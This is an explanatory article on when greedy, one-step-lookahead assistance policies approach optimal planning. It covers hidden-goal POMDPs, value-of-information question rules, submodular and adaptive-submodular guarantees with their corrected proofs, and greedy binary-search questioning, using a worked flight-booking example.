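# When greedy, one-step-lookahead help is good enough and when it fails badly

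## What does it mean to help one step at a time?

An assistant, human or machine, often has to help someone without knowing exactly what that person wants. It can plan by working out what each possible step would lead to, several steps ahead, and taking the first step of the best plan. Or it can follow a greedy, or "myopic", policy, which picks the action with the best score for the next step and ignores how that step affects later options. Greedy policies are very common and take little computation. They do nearly as well as full planning on some tasks and achieve almost nothing on others. Researchers in decision theory, robotics, combinatorial optimisation and language-model design have tried to work out which tasks are which.

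Suppose an assistant is booking a trip for someone who asked for a flight "at the end of the week", which could mean Friday or Saturday. On each turn, its possible actions are to ask which day, pay a small fee to hold a refundable fare, buy a fare that allows no changes or refunds, or wait. The state is whatever the assistant can see that matters for the next turns, such as today's fares and whether a hold is in place. The hidden goal is the day the person has in mind. The assistant's belief is the probability it gives each possible goal, say 60% for Friday and 40% for Saturday. The horizon is the number of turns left, and a policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history, including what to buy after each possible answer.

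A reward is a number that measures how good a step is for the person. Suppose a fixed fare earns 100 points if it is for the right day and loses 50 if it is for the wrong one. Asking a question subtracts 5 points because it takes the person's time. Placing a hold subtracts 3 points and freezes the price for either day. Without a hold, fares rise by 8 points a turn. These figures are only illustrative, but they are enough to make different policies choose different actions.

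### The hidden-goal problem

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave problems of this kind a standard form, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.) The person picks a goal at the start and keeps it. The assistant sees the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. The two take turns and share a reward, and the assistant can choose to do nothing on any of its turns.

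This is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which any part of the state may be hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that the general model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Most actions do some of both. For example, asking a question takes a turn, during which the fare goes up, and holding a Friday seat may prompt the person to object.

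The assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability of the new evidence under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the person starts to look at hotels for Friday night. Someone who means to fly on Friday does that half the time, and someone who means to fly on Saturday does it one time in ten. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the assistant, without asking, raises its probability of Friday from 60% to 0.30/0.34, about 88%.

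Later models loosen some of these assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies assistance games for robots, in which the person is a second player who may choose an action partly to inform the assistant. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation in which the task is hidden, each turn is a message, and a language model decides when to stop talking and carry out the task. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the goals change along the way. In its example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for twelve and then rules out dairy.

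### The planning equation

Write $V_t(s,b)$ for the most reward the assistant can expect with $t$ turns left, in state $s$ and with belief $b$. Then

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\,R(s,b,a)+\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid s,b,a)\,V_{t-1}(s_z,b_z)\Big].$$

The first term, $R(s,b,a)$, is the immediate reward of action $a$, averaged over the possible goals according to the belief. The second is the expected value of the best continuation. It adds up the best value the assistant could expect after each outcome $z$ (an answer, a change in price), given the new state and updated belief, weighted by the probability of that outcome. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count; in the trip example it is 1, so they count fully. The value is zero when no turns are left. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, give the same recursion with a single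 belief over the whole state.

A policy that is greedy for reward drops the second term. With two turns left, the trip comes out as follows.

| Action | Reward now | Best continuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the Friday fare | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Buy the Saturday fare | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask which day | −5 | 92 | 87 |
| Hold a refundable fare | −3 | 40 | 37 |
| Wait | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The Friday fare's 40 points are its expected reward, 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50. Asking loses 5 points now, but it lets the assistant buy the right fare for certain on the next turn, when the higher price takes off 8 points. A planner counts that later reward, so it asks. A policy that uses only the "reward now" column ranks asking last and buys the Friday fare, which is the wrong one four times in ten.

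The best first step also depends on the horizon. With three turns left, the assistant can hold the fare, then ask, then buy at today's price, for a total of 92. Holding is now the best first step, though it was a poor one with two turns left. A planner that looks only two steps ahead (a lookahead depth of two) would miss this.

A helper can't always plan to the end because the tree of possibilities grows too fast. With 10 actions and 2 outcomes for each, there are 20 branches after one turn and 20⁵, or 3.2 million, after five. Ross and colleagues add that the work at each branch grows with the square of the number of states.

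The count is only 3.2 million because the planner works backwards, choosing the best last action on each branch before choosing the action that precedes it. A complete five-step plan needs 31 decisions, one for every situation that could arise: one at the start, two after the first outcome, then four, eight and sixteen. With 10 options for each decision, the planner would otherwise have 10³¹ plans to compare. Kaelbling and colleagues represent such plans as trees, and much of their method consists of discarding trees that are not the best choice under any belief.

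With 10 available actions, a depth-one policy compares those 10 and looks no further ahead. An assistant that can ask anything it can put into words has far more than 10 options. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose a limited set of candidate questions and scores only those.

### Three rules called greedy

Authors use "greedy" and "myopic" for different rules. Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy greedy with respect to a value function if it maximises the immediate reward plus the function's estimate of all later reward, so even the optimal policy is greedy in this sense. Three rules that really are short-sighted are easy to confuse with one another.

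The immediate-reward rule in the table is to take the action with the highest expected reward on this turn. In the trip example, that action is buying.

The one-step question rule picks the question with the largest expected gain, as if no other question would follow. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, similarly define a myopic analysis as one that assumes only one more test will take place. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) uses "myopic" and "greedy" as synonyms for this approach. There are two kinds of gain, though, and the best question can depend on which one is used.

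One kind is information. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits:

$$H(b)=-\sum_g b(g)\log_2 b(g).$$

Entropy is zero when the assistant is sure and one bit when two goals are equally likely. At 60 to 40 it is 0.97 bits, and after the hotel search it falls to about 0.52. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.01. The answer is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict for someone who knew who the person was, so it reveals almost nothing about the person's identity. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, train a language model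 on information gain summed over *K* questions, and call the case *K* = 1 the myopic objective. With a larger *K*, a question also gets credit for the information gained from later questions.

The other kind of gain is a better decision. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. Its agent subtracts the cost of asking and asks only if the result is positive. In the trip example, knowing the day raises the expected value of buying from 40 to 100. Subtracting the cost of the question and the rise in the fare reduces this gain from 60 to 47.

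Now suppose the person also wants either a window or an aisle seat, with even odds, and the right seat is worth 4 points. The seat question yields a full bit, slightly more than the question about the day, so a rule that ranks questions by bits puts it first. But guessing the seat already earns 2 of the 4 points on average, so the answer can add only 2 more, less than the 5-point penalty for asking. Decision value is the better score when the aim is a good booking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, builds decision value into its test by using a solver to label each fact missing from the request with its regret, so the value of a question can be computed.

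A rule that scores questions by decision value accounts for the action that follows the answer, so it is a restricted two-turn plan in which the assistant asks once and then acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) computes the value of a question on that assumption. It also counts the correction an action may draw from the user as part of that action's value, since a wrong guess can be informative.

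The QMDP rule is short-sighted in a different place. Ross and colleagues trace it to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. For each possible goal $g$, the assistant works out the long-run value $Q_g(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ now and acting perfectly ever after, with the goal known. It then averages over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

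$$\max_a\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a).$$

The QMDP rule can plan any number of steps ahead in the world, but it accounts for the assistant's uncertainty only one step ahead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as an uncertain present followed by a fully informed future, and call it optimistic in general. On the trip with two turns left, holding the fare scores −3 + 100 = 97, waiting 92, asking 87 and buying the Friday fare 40, so the rule holds the fare. It adds no value to asking for the information in the answer, because it assumes the assistant will know the day by the next turn anyway.

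So in the same situation, one rule called myopic buys, another asks and a third holds. The label can shift even within one work. Fern and colleagues use "myopic" for a rule that offers whatever help the person is most likely to accept next, and describe the QMDP rule as "somewhat myopic". The rules also differ in their guarantees, the best-known of which cover rules that add one item or one question at a time and require diminishing returns. These guarantees do not cover an assistant that maximises immediate reward when a purchase is final, or the QMDP rule, which undervalues asking.

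### Good enough compared with what?

The literature mostly uses two measures. An approximation ratio is the value a policy is guaranteed to reach, as a fraction of the best possible value. A ratio of 0.8 guarantees at least 80% of the best value on any problem the guarantee covers. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than a stated benchmark. Fern and colleagues use an oracle as their benchmark, an assistant that knows the goal from the start.

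The immediate-reward rule earns 40 points on the trip. The best two-turn planner earns 87, so the rule gets 46% of the best value on this problem. An oracle would buy the right fare at once and earn 100, so the rule's expected regret is 60. The planner also has a regret of 13, because it loses points for asking the question and for the delay, and any policy that starts out unsure of the right fare will have some loss of this kind. If the person couldn't be reached to answer questions, buying the Friday fare would be the best available policy, and the same 40 points would be 100% of the best value.

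Adding the same number of points to every outcome also changes the ratio but not the regret. If the person gets an extra 1,000 points for travelling on any day, the ratio rises from 46% to 96% while the regret stays at 60. A ratio means little unless zero stands for something real, such as having learned nothing. Averages can mislead too, because the expected regret of 60 comes from no loss in six cases out of ten and a loss of 150 in the other four.

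When help means asking questions, it matters whether the benchmark strategy can adapt to the answers. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) separates how far ahead the questioner looks from whether it fixes the order of its questions beforehand or chooses each one based on the answers so far. These two choices give four strategies, so a greedy questioner that adapts may be compared with a far-sighted one that does not. *BALAR* (2026), a method for choosing both a question and which user to ask, states its guarantee relative to the best fixed set of question-user pairs. An adaptive plan could do better than that set, so the same ratio would be a stronger claim if the benchmark were the best adaptive plan.

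Another ratio has a confusingly similar name. *Adaptive Combinatorial Maximization* (2024) calls a policy α-approximate greedy if each pick has at least 1/α of the largest expected gain available on that round, and *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) uses a version that divides the gain by the item's cost. This ratio measures how closely a policy follows the greedy rule, so it can be 1 even on a task where the greedy rule does badly.

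## Why do diminishing returns make greedy choices nearly as good as planned ones?

The simplest setting for a guarantee has no hidden goal and no answers to wait for. An assistant picks *k* items from a list, and the person benefits from the set as a whole. A set function $f$ gives every set of items a value. It is monotone if an extra item never lowers the value, so that $f(A)\le f(B)$ whenever $B$ contains all of $A$. It is submodular if it has diminishing returns: for every such pair of sets, and every item $e$ outside $B$,

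$$f(A\cup\{e\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{e\})-f(B).$$

This means an item adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. The number of needs that a set of options meets has both properties, because each need counts only once, however many options meet it.

Suppose the assistant can pick two of three options. Options A and B each meet 100 needs, with no overlap. Option C meets 50 of A's needs, 50 of B's and one that neither A nor B meets. C meets 101 needs if picked first, 51 more if picked after A, and only 1 more if picked after both A and B. The greedy policy picks C first because it meets the most needs. It then picks A or B, which adds only 50, for a total of 151. A planner picks A and B and meets 200.

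Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy choice can do hardly any worse than this with two picks. If $f$ is monotone and submodular and the empty set is worth nothing, *k* greedy picks reach at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k$$

of the value of the best *k* items. For two picks that is 3/4, or 150 needs in the example. If A and B each met a million needs, and C half of each plus one, the greedy share would be within a millionth of 3/4, so nobody can improve the two-pick guarantee. It falls to 70% for three picks and 65% for ten, but it never drops below $1-1/e$, about 63%, where $e\approx2.718$ is the base of natural logarithms.

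### Why each pick closes part of the gap

Let $S_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ picks and $S^*$ the best set of *k* items. The gap $f(S^*)-f(S_i)$ is the value the greedy set still lacks. The proof uses three facts.

1. **Monotonicity.** If the assistant added all of $S^*$ to $S_i$, the result would be worth at least $f(S^*)$, because extra items do no harm. So the *k* items of $S^*$ would together close the whole gap.
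2. **Diminishing returns.** Added one after another, each of those items gains at most what it would gain if it were added to $S_i$ alone. The *k* separate gains, all measured from $S_i$, therefore sum to at least the gap, and at least one of them is 1/*k* of the gap or more.
3. **Greedy choice.** The greedy pick gains at least as much as that item.

Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction $1-1/k$ of the remaining gap. The gap starts at $f(S^*)$, so after *k* picks it is at most $(1-1/k)^k f(S^*)$. In the example, the gap starts at 200. The first pick, C, must close at least 100 and closes 101, leaving 99. The second must close at least 49.5 and closes 50. The example is so close to the worst case because both picks close barely more than the minimum.

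The same argument applies when the greedy policy gets more picks than the planner. With $\ell$ picks, it achieves at least $1-e^{-\ell/k}$ of the value of the best *k* picks, which is 86% for twice as many picks and 99% for five times as many. In the example, a third greedy pick meets all 201 needs.

Greedy choice does even better on easier tasks. If no two options overlap, each adds a fixed amount whatever else is in the set, and greedy choice is optimal, an observation that *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (2026) credits to Rado. A larger budget also makes the task easier. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, 2024) proves that when the budget is a fixed fraction *c* of all the options, an algorithm can reach $1-(1-c)^{1/c}$ of the best value. That is 75% when the budget is half the options and 65% when it is a tenth.

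### Can an efficient planner do better?

A planner could try every possible first item, or every starting pair, complete each start greedily and keep the best result. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, derived a formula for what this guarantees, which gives the following figures.

| Picks | Plain greedy | Every first item tried | Every first pair tried |
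|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.8% | 64.1% |

Each extra starting item multiplies the computation by roughly the length of the list. With 1,000 options and ten picks, a planner does about a thousand times as much computation to raise its guarantee from 65% to 69%. Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved that no algorithm can guarantee more with the same order of computation. According to *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, an algorithm that learns about $f$ only by looking up the values of sets needs exponentially many look-ups to beat the greedy ratio.

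That limit leaves open whether an algorithm could do better if it saw exactly which needs each option meets. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) showed that even then, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction of the best coverage that exceeds $1-1/e$ by any fixed amount. P ≠ NP is the standard assumption that, roughly, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

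In outline, Feige's proof turns a logical formula into a collection of sets of points. If the formula has a solution, some *k* of the sets cover every point without overlapping. If it is far from having one, the sets overlap much as random sets would. When each of *k* random sets contains 1/*k* of the points, together they miss a share of about $(1-1/k)^k$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as *k* grows. An algorithm that always achieved more than 63% of the best possible coverage could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart, which is NP-hard.

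These results describe worst cases on long lists. Someone choosing two of three options is better off comparing all three pairs. Greedy choice gets 75.5% even in the example of A, B and C, which was built to mislead it, so 63% is not a forecast of how it will do on an ordinary task.

### Choosing after seeing what happened

Usually an assistant sees how one step went before it picks the next. Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to this case in *Adaptive Submodularity*. In their setting each item has a hidden state, such as whether a sensor works, and the assistant sees the state only after picking the item. Let $\Phi$ stand for the states of all the items, which are random from the assistant's point of view, and $\psi$ for the observations so far, meaning the items already picked and their states. The conditional expected marginal benefit of an item $e$ is the value it should add, given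 those observations:

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(S_\psi\cup\{e\},\Phi)-f(S_\psi,\Phi)\;\big|\;\psi\big],$$

where $S_\psi$ is the set of items picked so far. The adaptive greedy policy picks the item with the largest $\Delta$, looks at its state and repeats.

The value function is adaptive monotone if $\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ge0$ for every item after every possible history. It is adaptive submodular if

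$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ge\Delta(e\mid\psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the observations in $\psi$ and possibly more. The inequality has to hold after every history that could happen, good news included. It also depends on the probabilities, so the same $f$ can satisfy it under one set of beliefs and violate it under another.

Suppose A, B and C are now sensors that watch 100, 100 and 101 rooms, with the same overlaps as before. Each works with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the installer learns whether a sensor works only after fitting it. At the start, C's expected gain is 50.5 rooms. After the installer fits A, C's expected gain falls to 25.5 if A works and stays at 50.5 if A is broken. Learning whether A works can therefore lower C's expected gain but never raise it.

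With two sensors to fit, the greedy policy fits C and then A. In expectation, C adds 50.5 rooms, and A adds 25 more if C works or 50 if it does not, for a total of 88. The best policy fits A first, then B if A works or C if A is broken, for an expected total of 100.25 rooms. The greedy policy achieves 88% of that.

*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a short proof that independent sensors satisfy the definition, provided the value is monotone and submodular in the sensors and their states. Observing other sensors does not change the probability that a given sensor works. That sensor's expected gain is therefore an average with the same weights before and after the observation, and because of diminishing returns, no term in the average increases.

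When states depend on each other, the property can fail. *Adaptive Submodularity* gives the example of items that are either all good or all bad, with even odds, where the value is the number of good items picked. The items could be sensors on one power supply. The first sensor has an expected gain of 1/2, but if it works, the expected gain of every other sensor doubles to 1, even though returns don't increase for any fixed set of states. Greedy choice is still optimal here, because any *k* sensors give *k*/2 on average. Adaptive submodularity is therefore enough for the guarantee, but a task can lack it and still suit a greedy policy.

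Whether returns diminish also depends on what the assistant sees. Golovin and Krause studied a marketer who gives a product to one person at a time and hopes that friends will copy each other. If the marketer sees everyone who adopts the product as a result, and which attempts at persuasion failed, the number of adopters is adaptive submodular even though the outcomes are correlated. An earlier version of their work made the same claim for a marketer who sees only whether the chosen person's immediate friends adopt the product. They retracted that claim, giving a counterexample with a chain of three people. Suppose Una always persuades Vic, and Vic persuades Wes nine times in ten. After giving the product to Una, the marketer expects to gain only 0.1 of an adopter by giving it to Wes, who probably has it already. If the marketer then gives it to Vic as well and sees that Vic fails to persuade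 Wes, the expected gain from giving it to Wes rises to 1.

### The adaptive guarantee and its proof

Theorem 5 of *Adaptive Submodularity* covers any value function that is both adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. Write $f_{\text{avg}}(\pi_{[\ell]})$ for the expected value of policy $\pi$ when it stops after $\ell$ picks. Let $\pi$ be α-approximate greedy, so that each pick has at least 1/α of the largest expected gain available, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy at all. Then

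$$f_{\text{avg}}(\pi_{[\ell]})>\big(1-e^{-\ell/(\alpha k)}\big)\,f_{\text{avg}}(\pi^*_{[k]}).$$

An exact greedy policy (α = 1) again achieves at least 63% of what the best policy achieves with the same number of picks, even when that best policy is adaptive rather than a fixed set. Al-Thani and colleagues point out that just writing down the best adaptive policy may take exponential space.

The proof follows the earlier one, with policies in place of sets. Suppose the greedy policy makes $i$ picks, and then the best policy runs from the beginning, ignoring what those picks revealed.

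- Adaptive monotonicity ensures that the two in sequence are worth at least as much as the best policy alone. The best policy's picks must therefore be able to close the gap.
- Adaptive submodularity limits what each of those picks can add. The best policy may reach an item only after several more observations, but by then the item's expected gain is no larger than it is now. The best policy makes at most *k* picks, so it adds at most *k* times the largest gain now available.
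- The greedy rule secures at least 1/α of that largest gain with its next pick.

Each pick closes at least $1/(\alpha k)$ of the gap, averaged over the histories the greedy policy might have seen, and the exponential follows as before. The middle step can fail when sensors share a power supply. A policy could pick one sensor and, if it worked, move on to others whose value had doubled as a result, so the gains available now would not limit later gains.

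Items may also have different costs. The policy then picks the item with the largest expected gain per unit of cost, and Golovin and Krause prove the same bound for a budget on total cost. However, if the money runs out when an item is only partly paid for, their policy keeps the item with a probability equal to the fraction paid. Suppose the budget is 100, one item costs 1 and is worth 2, and another costs 100 and is worth 100. The greedy policy buys the small item first because it offers more value per unit of cost. Under the theorem's convention, it then gets the large item with probability 99%. Under a strict budget, it can't buy the large item and ends up with a value of 2 out of a possible 100.

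Diminishing returns also reduce computation. An item's gain can only fall as more items are picked, so a gain calculated several picks ago is still an upper limit. If that old gain is below another item's current gain, the policy can skip the first item without recalculating. On two sensor-selection problems, this made Golovin and Krause's greedy policy about 4 to 40 times faster.

The policy doesn't have to see the result of each pick before making the next, either. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) presents a policy that picks items in batches and looks at the results only between batches. The number of batches grows in proportion to log *n* × log *k*, where *n* is the number of items, and the guarantee is almost the same 63%. The paper also proves that if the number of batches grows more slowly than log *n*, no policy can guarantee any fixed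 fraction of the best value.

### What if the scores or the probabilities are wrong?

The factor α accounts for inaccurate scoring, which weakens the guarantee gradually. If each pick has at least 80% of the best available gain, then α = 1.25 and the guarantee falls from 63% to 55%. If each pick has at least half the best gain, the guarantee is 39%.

Some errors are better described as a fixed amount than as a fraction. If each pick's expected gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the policy loses at most $\ell\varepsilon$ over $\ell$ picks, on top of the usual shortfall. This bound is useful when the assistant estimates gains by sampling possible states, because more samples can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small.

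Wrong beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose the assistant uses probabilities $p'$ when the true ones are $p$, and for every full combination of states

$$c\,p(\phi)\le p'(\phi)\le d\,p(\phi),\qquad c\le1\le d.$$

If a policy chooses greedily using estimated probabilities between $c$ and $d$ times the true ones, it misjudges the items' relative gains by a factor of at most $d/c$, so it is an α-approximate greedy policy with α = $d/c$. Estimates that are at most 20% too high or too low give α = 1.5 and a guarantee of 49%. If the estimates can be anywhere between half and double the true probabilities, α is 4 and the guarantee falls to 22%.

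This protection is limited because the condition applies to whole combinations of states. With ten independent sensors, a 10% error in the probability of each sensor's state can compound to a factor of 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6, in the probability of a combination. If the assistant gives zero probability to something that can happen, no positive *c* satisfies the condition and the bound guarantees nothing.

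### Reaching a target at the lowest cost

Sometimes the person needs a fixed amount of help, and the assistant tries to provide it with as few resources as possible. The assistant keeps picking until the value reaches a target *Q*. Guarantees for this task compare the resources it uses with the minimum needed, so the ratio is at least 1 and smaller is better.

The gap argument also limits how many items greedy choice needs to reach a target value $Q$. Suppose every item costs the same, values are whole numbers and the best set needs *k* items. After $\ell$ greedy picks the gap is less than $Qe^{-\ell/k}$. Once $\ell$ reaches $k\ln Q$ the gap is below 1, so it must be zero. Greedy choice therefore needs at most about $\ln Q$ times as many items as the best set. Wolsey's bound from 1982, which also covers unequal costs, is $1+\ln Q$. For a target of 1,000 that is 7.9, a much weaker guarantee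 than 63% of the best value. Efficient algorithms probably can't do much better, though. On an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Feige showed that none can guarantee a ratio below $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ for covering *n* points with as few sets as possible. Al-Thani and colleagues cite a later proof by Dinur and Steurer that needs only P ≠ NP.

Extending this to adaptive choice took more than ten years and several corrections. The 2011 journal version of *Adaptive Submodularity* stated the same logarithmic bound for adaptive policies. In *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, Nan and Saligrama (2017) found a faulty step in the proof and demonstrated it with an example of five equally likely patients and three medical tests.

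The proof defined each patient's stopping point as the last point in the testing at which average progress was still below a set threshold, and assumed that these stopping points divide the patients into separate groups. In the counterexample, the first test leaves patients 1, 2 and 3 together, and the next separates patient 2 from the other two. Patient 2's stopping point is the group {1, 2, 3}, because the next test takes that patient past the threshold. Patients 1 and 3 reach theirs one step later, at the group {1, 3}. The groups overlap, so the proof counted the costs of patients 1 and 3 twice, and the inequalities that followed no longer held.

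In 2017, Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker one that has a squared logarithmic bound and requires stronger forms of both adaptive conditions. At a target of 1,000, the new bound is 62.5.

Esfandiari and colleagues removed the stronger conditions and the square. They bounded the greedy policy's expected cost, counted in items, by

$$(c^*+1)\ln\frac{nQ}{\eta}+1,$$

where $c^*$ is the best expected cost and *n* the number of items on the list. The number η is the smallest amount by which a policy can fall short of the target, which is 1 when values are whole numbers. This bound grows with the length of the list. Al-Thani and colleagues got rid of that dependence and proved that the greedy policy's expected cost is at most

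$$4\Big(1+\ln\frac{Q}{\eta}\Big)$$

times the best. This is the bound as it now stands. It requires that the value be monotone and adaptive submodular, that it depend only on the states the assistant has observed, and that picking every item always reach the target. Their proof compares the chance that the greedy policy is still unfinished at a given time with the chance that the best policy is unfinished at a fixed fraction of that time.

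For a target of 1,000, the newer bound is 31.6. With 100 items of equal cost, the logarithm in the older bound is only 11.5, so the older bound is tighter. The newer bound has the advantage when the list is enormous or costs vary widely. The newer result also limits risk by bounding the average squared cost, which penalises occasional very high-cost runs. On that measure, the same greedy policy, with no change to its rule, is within a factor of $27(1+\ln(Q/\eta))^2$ of the best.

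The original bound holds when the items' states are independent, but not in general. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample with four items. The target is a single success, so *Q* = 1 and ln *Q* = 0. Both $1+\ln Q$ and its square then equal 1, so either bound would make greedy choice optimal, which it isn't in this example.

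In their example, each of four hidden coins is favourable with probability about 0.28. Test *a* succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 is favourable, test *b* if coin 3 or coin 4 is, and test *c* if coin 1 or coin 3 is. Each test costs 1, and a fourth item, which always succeeds, costs 3.6. The best policy tries *a*, then *b*, and then buys the sure success, for an expected cost of 2.50. At the start all three tests look equally good, so a greedy policy may begin with *c*. If *c* fails, coins 1 and 3 are both unfavourable, so *a* and *b* can each succeed through only one remaining coin. Starting with *c* therefore has an expected cost of 2.88, or 15% more. Slightly different prices would make *c* the only greedy choice. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a case where greedy costs 30% more. So the squared bound was also false, and the constant 4 in the current bound can't be lowered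 below 1.3.

Capping an adaptive submodular value at a target *Q* can destroy the adaptive submodularity that the theorem requires. Esfandiari and colleagues showed this, contradicting a claim in *Adaptive Submodularity*. For example, suppose an item is equally likely to be worth exactly 1 or a coin flip between 0 and 2, and a second item, worth nothing, reveals which. The first item's expected gain is 1 whether or not the second has been seen. If the total value is capped at 1, the coin flip is worth only 0.5, so the first item's expected gain starts at 0.75 and rises to 1 if the second item reveals that the first is worth exactly 1. An assistant with a target therefore has to check the capped value directly. Independent items pass this check, because capping an ordinary submodular function preserves diminishing returns.

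If the person can use partial help while waiting for the rest, it makes more sense to measure the value they still lack, summed over all time steps. Golovin and Krause prove that the greedy policy's total is at most 4 times the best possible, whatever the target. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

### Two kinds of task outside the theory

Golovin and Krause name synergy as one of two features that put a task beyond these guarantees. Their extreme case is a treasure hunt in which the states of a group of items jointly encode the treasure's location, so observations are worth little until the searcher has enough of them to work it out. Because such tasks lack diminishing returns, a greedy policy can miss almost all of the available value. Sometimes the policy can instead follow a substitute score that has diminishing returns even though the real objective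 does not.

The trip-booking problem contains a small synergy of this kind. The answer "Friday" raises the expected value of buying the Friday fare from 40 points to 92. The problem is therefore not adaptively submodular, because adaptive submodularity requires that no observation raise an action's expected gain.

The other feature is an action that changes the hidden state. The theorems assume that each item's state is settled before the assistant begins, and that picking the item only reveals it. In a general POMDP, a suggestion may change what the person wants, or a repair may break a part that worked. The theorems also assume that the value of a finished set of items doesn't depend on the order in which the assistant picked them. Under that assumption, asking which day the person wants to fly would be worth as much after buying a non-refundable ticket as before.

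## When can an assistant choose its questions greedily?

A question normally reveals something about the person's goal without changing it, which removes one of the two obstacles to applying the theory of diminishing returns. The other obstacle is synergy, where answers are worth more together than separately. Whether synergy arises depends on how the answers relate to the goal and on what the assistant counts as progress.

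### Halving the possibilities

Suppose a person has one of eight equally likely goals and will answer any yes/no question about it. An assistant that asks about one goal at a time needs 4.4 questions on average and may need seven. If it instead asks whether the goal is among the first four, and keeps halving the goals that remain, it always needs three.

Generalized binary search extends this idea to unequal probabilities and limited lists of questions. It picks the question that should rule out the most probability, or the most per unit of cost if costs differ. Let $a$ be the total prior probability of the remaining goals for which the answer would be "yes", and $b$ the total for "no". A "yes" has probability $a/(a+b)$ and rules out $b$, while a "no" has probability $b/(a+b)$ and rules out $a$. The expected amount is therefore

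$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

With eight goals, the first halving question scores 0.5 and a question about a single goal scores 0.22.

If answers are noise-free, meaning that the goal determines the answer to every question, the probability ruled out has diminishing returns after every possible history, which makes it adaptive submodular. Each answer can only remove goals, so $a$ and $b$ never grow, and $2ab/(a+b)$ can't rise unless one of them does.

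*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) derives from this property that the expected number of questions under greedy questioning is at most $\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the best possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely goal. This factor is 3.1 for eight equally likely goals and 7.9 for a thousand. The derivation uses the theorem on reaching a target, whose proof Nan and Saligrama later faulted, but the logarithmic growth doesn't depend on that theorem. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) credits Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004) with earlier logarithmic bounds. Finding a policy whose factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of goals is NP-hard.

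Needing eight times as many questions as necessary would still be a poor result, and greedy questioning usually does much better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the lists of questions that people actually use, which nearly always include one that splits the remaining probability roughly in half. If the assistant can always find a question whose chance of a "yes" is within $\delta$ of one half, it needs on average at most

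$$\frac{H}{h(\tfrac12+\delta)}$$

questions. Here $H$ is the entropy of the goal in bits, and $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no answer that has probability $p$ of being "yes". Each question removes at least $h(\tfrac12+\delta)$ bits on average, and there are only $H$ bits to remove. No strategy can average fewer than $H$ yes/no questions, so the bound also limits how far greedy questioning can fall behind the best plan.

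On two collections of labelled images, the greedy questioner always found a question within 0.22 of an even split for birds and within 0.17 for animals. It therefore needed at most 17% more questions than the entropy for birds and 9% more for animals.

Loveland showed in 1985 that for some unhelpful lists, greedy questioning needs at least $n/16$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $n$ is the number of possible goals. For large $n$, these cases must include an extremely unlikely goal, because otherwise the logarithmic bound would rule them out.

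### When each answer adds less information

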